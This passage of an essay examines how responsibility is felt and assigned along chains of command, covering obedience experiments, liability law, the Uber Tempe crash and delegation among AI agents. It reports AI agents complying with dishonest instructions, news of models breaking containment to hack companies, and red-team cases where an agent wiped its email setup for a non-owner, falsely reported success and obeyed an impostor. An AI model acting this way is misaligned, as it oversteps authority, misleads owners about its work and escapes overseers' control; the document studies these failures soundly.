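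On average, agents estimated the gap at 437 milliseconds when they chose and 487 when they obeyed, so obeying seems to have weakened their sense of agency. Commanders' estimates were almost identical when they gave orders and when they watched, at 477 and 475. Their estimates should have been shorter when they gave orders if the sense of agency had passed to them. Caspar and colleagues had called the possibility that neither person feels like the author of the shock "socially pessimistic".

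The commanders in this experiment judged the gap after somebody else's keypress. In a second experiment, with 31 women, commanders sent orders by pressing a key and judged the gap between their own keypress and the tone. Their estimates still did not differ significantly between orders the agent had to follow and orders the agent could ignore. But the gap now included the agent's reaction time, which made it longer and more variable, so a real difference would have been harder to detect.

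Participants' own ratings of how responsible they had felt are less gloomy.

| Role | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who chooses freely | 89% | 83% |
| Agent who must obey | 41% | 37% |
| Commander whose order the agent must obey | 82% | 90% |
| Commander whose order the agent may ignore | not tested | 42% |

Commanders whose orders were binding felt about as responsible as agents who chose for themselves. By this measure, responsibility moved up the chain to someone who felt it. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders were reporting what they knew they should feel. That is possible, but the commanders at least recognised how much influence they had. Their ratings also fell, to 64%, when a computer replaced their chosen instruction to the agent with a random one.

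The number of shocks does not clearly support the pessimistic view either. In the first experiment, participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60) than they gave as free agents (29.2). In the second, they ordered fewer as commanders (31.3) than they gave as free agents (36.3). Caspar and colleagues suggest that the results differed because of what the victims knew. Victims in the first experiment knew who had made each decision, but those in the second could not tell whether the agent was obeying or choosing, so agents could pass off their own choices as the commander's orders. The researchers proposed this explanation only after seeing the results, and these experiments did not test it directly. If it is right, what people do depends partly on whether others can trace their decisions to them.

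### A longer chain, with a robot at the end

In many organisations, the person who gives an order is passing on somebody else's. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, had participants send orders to give or withhold shocks. As commanders, they chose the orders themselves, and either a human or a simple button-pressing machine carried them out. As intermediaries, they relayed the experimenter's orders to a human.

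Intermediaries rated their responsibility at 56% in both of the paper's studies. In the first study, commanders gave similar ratings whether they directed the machine (82%) or a human (81%). In the second, they felt more responsible with the machine (86%) than with a human (76%), perhaps because there was nobody else to share the responsibility. Commanders ordered almost the same number of shocks whether they directed the machine or a human. The researchers collected time estimates only in the second study and could use them for 28 of its 48 participants. These estimates did not differ significantly between commanders and intermediaries.

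Although intermediaries felt less responsible than commanders, ten participants in each study (20 of the 88 people tested) refused to pass on at least some of the orders to give a shock. A machine that always follows instructions removes this safeguard, even if the person directing it feels more responsible.

### Someone else who could have acted

People can lose some of their sense of agency without receiving any orders. *Beyond self-serving bias* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2017) found that people felt less in control of the results of their actions when another person could have acted instead, even though it was always obvious who had acted. A follow-up, *Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018), had participants press a button to stop an inflating balloon before it burst. They lost a few points for stopping it and many if it burst. After stopping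 it, they rated their control about half a point lower on an eight-point scale if another player could have stepped in. *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* (El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami, 2022) similarly reports that people felt less responsible for gambles they made as members of a team.

A first officer who sets the altitude might therefore feel a little less in control of it because the captain could have set it. A computer partner can have the same effect. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) ran a similar game online with a program called Bobby. When Bobby could step in, participants' ratings of control fell from 69 to 63 out of 100 in one experiment and from 72 to 62 in another. The ratings did not fall significantly when Bobby only watched. Participants also acted less often with Bobby as a partner, but this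 may only be because Bobby sometimes acted first.

Intentional binding moved in the opposite direction. When Bobby could act, the gap between action and outcome seemed shorter, which would normally imply a stronger sense of agency. Le and colleagues point to evidence that binding can occur when one event causes another without anyone intending it. If so, the commanders' unchanged time estimates in the shock experiments are poor evidence that they felt no authorship. The two measures sometimes agree, though. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012) reports that as a machine took over more of a task, people's time estimates lengthened step by step and their ratings of agency changed accordingly.

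### Vague instructions to a machine

The commanders who directed the button-pressing machine had to choose exactly what it did. People often give looser instructions, and Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested how this affects honesty in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants earned more money for reporting higher die rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it.

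| How people made the report | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Gave the machine explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a goal for the machine, between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

The less exactly people had to specify what the machine should do, the more of them cheated. Moving a dial towards profit can produce false reports without the person plainly ordering a lie, as they would by writing a rule that turns every rolled one into a six. Part of the gap may arise because dial settings are hard to interpret, since a person who moves the dial a little way towards profit may not be thinking of false reports. But explicit rules leave no such doubt, and people who wrote them still cheated more than people who made the reports themselves.

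In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for large language models or for other people. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked the human agents to, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The human agents who refused were a safeguard, as were the intermediaries who would not pass on an order to give a shock.

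### Whether anyone feels responsible

Together, these experiments suggest an objection to assigning responsibility through a chain of command. The subordinate can feel that the decision was the superior's, while the superior can feel distant from an act someone else performed. An organisation could then reassign responsibility up or down the chain on paper without anyone feeling responsible. The danger is greater in a long chain, because each person in the middle can point to both the person who gave the order and the person who carried it out.

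The objection is well supported for subordinates. In both 2018 experiments, subordinates under orders rated their responsibility less than half as high, and their time estimates lengthened. The objection is much weaker for superiors, because it depends on a disputed measure that conflicts with what they reported. In the second experiment, the agent's and the commander's ratings added up to about the same total whether the agent had to obey (127%) or could ignore the order (125%), so freedom to refuse appears to have moved felt responsibility from one person to the other.

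People may also act carefully without a strong sense of authorship. In the Berlin monitoring experiments, people working in pairs felt as responsible as people working alone but checked less, until the researchers promised individual feedback. An organisation that can see each person's actions may therefore need to worry less about how responsible they feel.

Training might strengthen the feeling as well. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared Belgian soldiers and civilians using similar shocks and tones. Civilian students showed the usual difference in time estimates between choosing and obeying. First-year officer cadets showed no reliable difference, because their estimates were relatively long even when they chose freely. Privates with several years of service were much the same. Senior cadets, who had spent about five years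 learning to answer for their own actions and those of the people under them, resembled the civilians.

This is encouraging but does not show that the training made the difference. The researchers compared separate groups instead of following the same cadets over time. When free to choose, senior cadets differed significantly from privates, who had much less education, but not from junior cadets (p = .078). The junior cadets in the first of the paper's two studies had only just started their course, so long exposure to military life cannot explain their results. However, junior cadets who later left had a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed, which makes it less likely that the senior cadets had simply felt more responsible from the start.

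The senior cadets' stronger sense of agency also appeared only when they were free to choose. Under orders, their time estimates did not differ from the other soldiers', although their brains responded more strongly to the tone that followed each action. But *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025) reports that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even to spare somebody a shock. Someone trained for command may therefore still find it hard to see a refusal as their own decision.

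Organisations can also require superiors to say exactly what they want. The die-roll experiments support this, since exact orders would make it harder for superiors to leave the unpleasant part to somebody else. An airline manager who tells crews to "make up time" can deny responsibility for a rushed approach more easily than one who has to order them to continue it. But a crew that must obey an exact order could also feel that the approach is the manager's responsibility.

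Military law tries to keep both commanders and soldiers responsible by requiring soldiers to follow orders but refuse illegal ones. The 2020 experiments by Caspar and colleagues could not test whether a stronger sense of agency helps soldiers refuse, because hardly any participants disobeyed.

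## Naming a responsible person in law

Under military law, one can usually identify who gave an order and who obeyed it. But in a ministry or a large company, dozens of people may have contributed to a decision, and each can honestly say that somebody else mattered more. Lawmakers have tried to address this problem by requiring organisations to name a responsible person in advance.

### The problem of many hands

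When many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*.

The traditional answer is to hold the person at the top responsible for everything. According to the unsigned student notes in Wikisum's *Thompson*, Thompson objected that real politics does not follow a tidy chain of authority and that superiors have imperfect control over their subordinates, so this answer blames superiors for things they could not have prevented. He also objected that it can protect the guilty. Thompson (2014) later wrote in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that a political leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that people often stop looking for anyone else at fault.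 For example, a minister who accepts full responsibility for a failed computer system may shield the official who approved it without testing it.

Blaming the whole organisation is no better, because it treats an official who protested against a bad plan the same as one who pushed it through. Thompson preferred to judge people individually, and held them responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

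*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it excuses one person, it excuses each of the others too, so nobody is responsible. Suppose two managers both sign an order that needs only one signature. Neither could have stopped the order alone, so neither is responsible by Naumov and Tao's definition. Thompson counts both signatures as causes, because each would have been necessary if the other had been missing. He also limits the excuse of ignorance. An executive who presses a crew to finish an oil well quickly can be responsible without foreseeing which safety procedure the crew will skip, if the executive should have known that crews under such pressure cut corners.

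In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) say that Thompson and others were "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short. Thompson agrees that investigators could pursue individual responsibility much further than they usually do. But he argues that after a big oil spill or a financial crisis, the individual mistakes still add up to far less than the damage.

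His remedy is for the organisation to appoint overseers after a failure, to monitor how it works and change it where necessary. If they neglect that duty, everyone will know whom to blame for the next failure, even if many people contributed to it. Overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because people learn most about an organisation from friends inside it.

To design such a role, reformers have to know who did what. Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for writing that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, which left reformers unsure whose job to change. His cases illustrate the proposal well, but they don't test whether appointing overseers prevents disasters.

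### Three ways to name someone

Under aviation law, each flight has one commander, who holds the "final authority" described earlier. This suits a flight because the crew is small, the trip lasts a few hours, and the commander is on board throughout. At a bank, one person can never see everything that matters at once.

In 2013, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other financial firms since 2019. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires a firm seeking the regulators' approval for a senior manager to submit a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the "aspects of the affairs" of the firm that the person will manage.

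If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulators can penalise the manager for not taking the steps that "a person in the senior manager's position could reasonably be expected to take". The regulators have to prove that the manager failed to take those steps. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before it took effect.

TSB's case shows that the duty can apply to technology run by another company. In 2018, the bank moved its customers to a new computer platform, built and operated by a sister company, and many of them could not get into their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised the supplier properly. The manager should have obtained better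 evidence that the supplier was ready, but did not have to understand every line of the software.

The EU's AI Act requires oversight by people closer to the machine. It regulates "high-risk" systems most heavily, including many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer keeps the legal duty and pays any fine.

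| | Aviation | UK Senior Managers regime | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the law names | One pilot in command | A senior manager for each area of the business | One or more overseers, chosen by the deployer |
| What that person does | Commands the flight | Manages the area | Monitors the system and overrides it if necessary |
| Whom regulators can penalise | The pilot | The manager and the firm | Normally the deployer |

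A companion provision, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. In terms of the design rule from automated driving, Article 26 deals with the overseer's authority and Article 14 with much of the overseer's ability. If organisations follow both, the overseer should have real power. But according to IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance specialists, firms preparing for the Act tend to assume that an organisational chart is enough. A chart may show who is in charge, but it doesn't show whether that person has been trained or has time to oversee the system.

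Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, though warnings and training had mixed results in the experiments described earlier.

### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 adds a redundant check for systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until "at least two natural persons" have separately verified and confirmed it. Either person can therefore prevent the action, as can either of the two officers who must act together to launch a Minuteman missile.

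Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 1% of the false matches, but also only 81% of the true ones. The rule therefore protects innocent people, but it also means missing more of the people being sought. If the second checker adopts the first one's answer, the figures return to 10% and 90%, and the second checker adds nothing. The word "separately" should rule out the primed checks that were common among hospital nurses, but only if organisations keep the first answer from the second checker.

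The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of these systems, so the check may be missing where a false match could lead to an arrest.

### Which duties apply now

Neither oversight duty applies yet. Both were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

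| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
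| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices |

The same amendments softened the duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Older systems will often be exempt from the oversight duties even after 2027. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore keep using an old hiring tool for years without the Act requiring it to assign anyone to oversee the tool. Other laws still apply, including the data protection rules that Kupfer and colleagues described to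 their recruiters.

### What the British regulators found

The PRA published an evaluation of the Senior Managers regime in December 2020, in which about 95% of the firms it surveyed said that the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, reviewed the regime in banks in 2019, relying mainly on interviews. It found that many firms struggled to explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

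These are mostly opinions that firms gave their regulators about whether the regulators' policy worked, so the respondents had a reason to be polite. The opinions help show whether managers understand their duties, and they make it unlikely that firms simply ignored the regime. They are weak evidence that it prevented misconduct, because people can feel responsible and still check less, as they did in Berlin. Researchers could test this better by comparing misconduct in banks and insurers between 2016 and 2018, when the regime covered only the banks.

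British regulators have so far applied their existing rules on senior managers' responsibilities to AI. In 2022, they asked whether AI needed new rules, and most respondents thought the existing ones were enough. Responsibility therefore falls on whoever manages the business that uses the AI, and on managers with general duties for technology or risk.

If a bank had a single manager for AI, its head of lending might stop asking how the lending model worked. Leaving responsibility with the manager of each area avoids this, but managers are then unsure what counts as reasonable steps when they can't inspect a supplier's model. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year, covering how much assurance senior managers should have about AI that might harm customers.

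### Moral crumple zones

Naming a responsible person can also make it easier to blame the wrong one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents after which responsibility fell on a person who had limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. This may be intentional or unintentional.

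Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner. *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column on the blog Memex, applies the idea to the safety driver of an Uber test car. Elish studied well-publicized accidents, so the paper shows that such misplaced blame occurs but not how common it is. The concept is also easy to overuse. Operators sometimes do cause accidents, and an operator who could have prevented one still bears some blame even if the machine also failed.

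### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Behind the wheel sat one operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

Investigators found that the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. *Blind Spot*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the timing of the last moments.

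| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg |
| 1.5 | It plans to steer around her, treating her as a stationary obstacle |
| Just under 1.5 | It identifies a moving bicycle on a collision course and drops the plan |
| 1.2 | The car is travelling at 40 mph |
| 0.2 | The system alerts the operator, who grabs the wheel |

At 40 mph, a car travels about 12 feet in 0.2 seconds, so the alert was useless. Because the system's emergency braking and steering behaved erratically, Uber's developers had disabled them. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, which was not compatible with the test system, according to Streetsblog USA. The operator was therefore the only safeguard left in an emergency.

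Less than five months earlier, two people would have been in the car. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its crews to one person, while other companies, such as Cruise, used two. Uber said the second person had mainly recorded data, which staff could do afterwards from the car's logs. The Berlin experiments suggest that a second person would not necessarily have doubled the attention on the road. But anyone in the passenger seat would have seen that the operator was watching a video on a phone.

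In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed contributing factors including Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

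A camera inside the car recorded Uber's operators, but the NTSB found that the company rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber could have used them to give operators individual feedback, which had restored people's monitoring in Berlin.

Only one of these people, the operator, faced criminal charges. In 2019, prosecutors said they had found no basis for charging Uber. The following year, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

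The Tempe crash is only partly a case of a moral crumple zone, because the operator had real control and did not use it. At 40 mph, the car would have covered about 330 feet in 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. But Uber had given one person hours of watching a machine that usually worked, with no colleague and little supervision, and decades of research predict that attention will lapse in such a job. It was fair to hold the operator responsible, but the people who could have prevented similar lapses across the whole fleet should have been held responsible too.

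Uber later told the investigators that its updated software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact, but no operator could have ordered that update.

### Who is liable for an AI agent

Unlike the car in Tempe, which had an operator inside, an AI agent, which carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, may act when no human is watching. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* called the question of who is liable for harm to consumers "wide open". In August, Stan's *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of containment and hacked other companies, and that it was legally unclear who was liable. In December, Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* still described essential gaps in liability, especially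 for the companies that develop the models.

TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* argues that an agent's autonomy does not give anyone immunity. This is compatible with the other three, because a court can be sure that some human or company must answer for the damage and still have no settled way to decide which one.

Suppose a retailer tells an agent to find out what its suppliers charge other customers, and the agent breaks into a supplier's database. The retailer did not ask for a break-in. A software firm provided the agent's tools, and an AI company trained the underlying model. The main US hacking law covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation, and nobody here intended that. The supplier could sue for negligence, but it would face the problem of many hands, this time among companies instead of officials, because each company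 can argue that one of the others was better placed to prevent the harm.

There are good arguments for holding either the retailer or the AI company liable. The retailer chose to use the agent, decided what it could access and stood to profit. The AI company is the only one of the three that can retrain the model, and it can spread the cost of testing over all its customers. If only the retailer is liable, the AI company has less reason to fix a fault that harms other people's suppliers. If only the AI company is liable, the retailer has less reason to limit what the agent can access.

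### A duty without the evidence

Even where the law is clear about which organisation must answer for a decision, that organisation may be unable to explain what happened. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot, 25 November 2026) describes this gap in European law. A lender that declines an application with an AI's help may have to explain the decision, but the model, the data and the software around them may belong to several other companies.

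The lender's records often show what went into the AI service and what came out, but often omit the model version, the full instructions it received, the documents it retrieved and the thresholds used to turn its output into a decision. The supplier may since have updated the model, so running the application again could give a different answer.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A lender that has never had the supplier's logs can therefore comply and still be unable to explain its decision. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, investigators could reconstruct the last six seconds because the car had recorded them and a public body had the power to obtain the recordings.

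A lender can demand records from its suppliers by contract, though a small firm may have little bargaining power against a large AI company. The law can also count missing evidence against whoever should have it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, does this for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help the supplier whose database the agent broke into. Better technical records of who delegated what to which agent would help in both cases.

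### Whom to name

The best argument for naming individuals is that it gives somebody a reason to act before anything goes wrong. A manager who will have to show what steps they took can insist on another test, delay a launch or refuse to sign. Colleagues know whom to tell about a problem, and investigators know where to start. An organisation that has to write down who is responsible for a system may also discover that nobody is. These benefits don't depend on severe punishment, and the burden of naming someone is small compared with the harm from a failed bank or a fatal crash.

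The best argument against naming a responsible person is that it can replace a safeguard. An organisation with somebody to blame may feel less need to fix the system, while everyone else can assume that the named person is dealing with it. People who fear personal penalties may spend their time collecting proof of their diligence, or hide mistakes that others could learn from. Sole responsibility also does not guarantee attention, since the operator in Tempe had no colleague to rely on and still watched a video.

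The named person's power matters a great deal. A chief executive can answer for everything but directly controls little of it, which is why Thompson objected to placing all responsibility at the top. An operator can act in the moment but has no say over staffing, software or working hours. The British regime is aimed at managers between these two levels, such as TSB's chief information officer, who can change how a particular part of the business runs.

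Uber could have named an executive to approve the change from two operators to one, and required that person to show how the company would know whether the remaining operator was watching the road. That executive would have had a reason to ask for the camera recordings, though the operator would still have been responsible for watching the road.

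## Chains of delegation among AI agents

An AI agent can pass part of its work to a second agent, which can pass it on again. At each step in this delegation chain, the instruction can lose something that the person who gave it took for granted.

### A database clean-up

Maya runs a furniture shop that guarantees its sofas for ten years. She asks a coordinating agent to clean up the customer database, by which she means merging duplicates and removing obvious junk. The coordinator takes this to mean removing inactive customers, and tells a second agent to delete the records of everyone who has bought nothing for two years. The second agent deletes 4,000 records, including 600 for customers whose guarantees are still running, and reports that the job is done.

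| Step | Who has authority | Who has the relevant information | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya asks for a clean-up | Maya | Maya knows about the guarantees, but not what the database contains | Maya |
| The coordinator orders the deletion | The coordinator, and Maya if it asks her | Maya. The coordinator has only her request | Maya |
| The second agent deletes 4,000 records | The second agent, and the coordinator if it steps in | The second agent can read the guarantee dates, but has no instruction that they matter | Maya |
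| The second agent reports back | Nobody can undo the deletion without a backup | The second agent has a list of what it deleted. Maya has one line saying it has finished | Maya |

Authority passes down the chain, but Maya remains accountable because neither agent can face consequences for what it did. Her software suppliers might also be liable, but the law on that is unsettled. Maya has half of the information needed to prevent the mistake and the second agent has the other half, but nothing makes either of them share it.

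*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) identifies three problems with delegation among agents: the decision spreads over several steps, the evidence about it ends up in several places, and it becomes unclear who is responsible. When Maya asked for a tidier database for her shop, the coordinator chose a two-year cut-off and the second agent applied it. This deleted customers with guarantees, though nobody had decided to delete them.

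Maya, like the lender whose suppliers held the records, may be unable to find out what went wrong. Solozobov lists six kinds of record that an investigator needs to reconstruct an automated decision, such as the logic behind it and any human override. Solozobov judges that a simple rule-based program supplies five of the six almost automatically, while a group of agents fully supplies none. This comparison is theoretical rather than measured, and agents with good logging might do better.

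### Transferring responsibility with the task

Tomašev and colleagues want the two parties to every handover to agree in advance on the agent's role, the limits on what it may do, how often it reports and how the delegator will check the result, as well as on the task itself. If nobody could check the result, they want the delegator to break the task into smaller pieces until somebody can. Nobody could check the result of "Clean up the database" because Maya never said what a clean database looks like, but somebody could check the result of "Merge records that share an email address and a phone number."

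Responsibility can pass along a chain of delegation one link at a time. Suppose agent A hires agent B, which hires agent C. B has to check C's work and send A a signed report on it. A checks B's own work and whether B checked C's. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims it from B, and B claims it from C, so B can't avoid liability by blaming C. An agent is responsible for every link, but A never looks at C's work directly. In a longer chain, half a dozen signed reports could all depend on one agent's inspection of the data, which is much weaker evidence than half a dozen independent checks.

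The person at the start of a long chain can't realistically audit agents several links away. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", agreed points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. If there were a firebreak before any deletion, the coordinator would have to accept full liability for the result or go back to Maya, who could ask to see the list.

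The first option would mean little unless a company or an insurer backed the agent financially, because software has no money of its own. Tomašev and colleagues suggest insurance, as well as deposits that an agent forfeits if its work fails. These could compensate Maya for the lost records but not restore them, so stopping to ask is the better option before a deletion.

### Agents that are too compliant

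Programming an agent to stop at a fixed point is easier than making it recognise for itself that an instruction needs questioning. Tomašev and colleagues warn that training tends to make AI models agreeable and inclined to follow instructions, so a subordinate agent may be less likely to challenge a bad request from a person or another agent.

They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. They argue that for current AI systems this range covers any instruction that does not trigger a safety filter. An instruction to delete old customer records would probably not trigger one, so the records would be deleted without any agent questioning the coordinator's misunderstanding.

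Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request is permissible but ambiguous, and then question it or ask a human. They would save these queries for important or uncertain cases, because a person who gets forty a day may start approving them out of habit.

Their recommendation of steeper authority gradients for irreversible tasks seems to conflict with their warning about compliance, because objections are most valuable when nobody can undo the action. The two are compatible if the gradient restricts who may act but not who may object. The second agent would then need Maya's approval to delete anything, but could halt the job or raise a concern with her without going through the coordinator.

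Maya could also make the task reversible by allowing the second agent to hide records but not delete them, and having the database erase hidden records after 60 days. If a customer complained before then, she could restore the record.

### Permissions that expire

Software can enforce some of these limits. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a digital identity system that ties each agent to a human owner. The system uses pairs of cryptographic keys. The owner keeps one key in each pair private and publishes the other. A signature made with the private key is practically impossible to forge, and anyone can check it with the public key.

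In Maya's case, she would sign a statement that gives the coordinator's public key, what the coordinator may do and when the permission expires. Before obeying the coordinator, the database would check Maya's signature and the expiry date, make the coordinator prove that it holds the matching private key, and consult a register of cancelled permissions in case Maya had withdrawn the permission. She could not plausibly deny afterwards that she had authorised the coordinator. Ramil and colleagues add "fingerprints" of the agent's underlying model and of its behaviour, to reveal whether somebody has swapped in a different model under the same name.

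The coordinator should not hand its full permission to the second agent. Tomašev and colleagues describe access tokens that each holder can restrict further. Maya's token might cover the whole customer database until Friday, and the coordinator could pass on a version that allows only reading customer records, and only until five o'clock today. The second agent could then list inactive customers but not delete them.

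A signed permission proves that Maya authorised an agent, but not that she would have wanted what it did. If her token allows deletion, an agent that deletes 600 guarantees is acting with proper authorisation. Tomašev and colleagues also mention the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks an agent with valid permissions into misusing them. Credentials are therefore more useful for establishing who is accountable than for catching a bad instruction.

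### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a small group of agents. The agents had email accounts, file storage, a chat server and almost unlimited control of their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it.

In the case most like Maya's, a researcher who did not own an agent called Ash emailed it a secret and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. When the researcher persisted, Ash offered to reset the whole email account, asked for confirmation, and wiped its email setup. It then reported success, although its owner could still see the message on the provider's website. Ash asked for approval before taking a drastic step, much as a firebreak would require, but it asked someone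 who had no authority to approve it.

In another test, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner by changing their display name to the owner's. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash detected that the account number was still the same and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name, deleted the files containing its memory and instructions, and reassigned administrative access. Requiring a signed permission would have helped, because the impostor could not have produced the owner's signature.

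Shapira and colleagues argue that the agents' power to act exceeded their understanding. The agents could install software and rewrite their own instructions, but could not reliably tell when a task was beyond their ability or when to defer to their owner. This violates the design rule from automated driving that nobody should have more authority than ability.

Agents sometimes corrected each other. One called Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another called Mira complied. When they discussed it, Doug warned that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira agreed to stop complying. On another occasion, a researcher emailed both agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had stolen the owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected the claim, but they relied on confirmation from one of the supposedly stolen accounts. Because both made the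 same error, their agreement did not make their conclusion more reliable.

Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault for Ash's lost email but leave the question open. Their candidates are the researcher who made the request, Ash itself, the owner who had not set up access controls, the developers who gave the agent such wide powers, and the company that trained the model. Ash cannot be accountable in the sense used here, but the other four could each blame one another.

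These cases are direct evidence about authority and responsibility, but they don't show how often agents fail, because the researchers were looking for any failure they could find. Some attacks failed. For example, one agent refused more than a dozen versions of a message that used fake administrator tags.

### Coordinators that cannot see the work

An organisation might put one agent in charge of the others, as airlines put a captain in charge of the crew. But even a coordinator with full authority may receive only a report that its subordinates have finished.

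*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) includes a theorem on how a coordinator's checks reduce the chance of failure. Suppose *n* agents each do a separate part of a job, each part goes wrong with probability *p*, and the job fails if any error survives. Without a check, the chance of failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a coordinator catches a share *d* of the errors, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

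If ten agents each have a 2% chance of error and any error fails the job, an unchecked job fails 18% of the time. A coordinator that catches three-quarters of the errors reduces this to 5%, but one that can't see the agents' work catches none, whatever its rank. The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent, whereas a coordinator that misreads an instruction such as "clean up" misdirects all its subordinates at once.

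*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared team structures using 260 combinations of model, task and structure. In centralised groups, a coordinator divided up the work and checked it. In flat groups, agents debated until they agreed. In independent groups, agents never communicated, and the system joined their answers. Every arrangement had the same total computing budget. The table shows average success rates on four of the six sets of tasks.

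| Task | One agent | Centralised | Flat | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-style game | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

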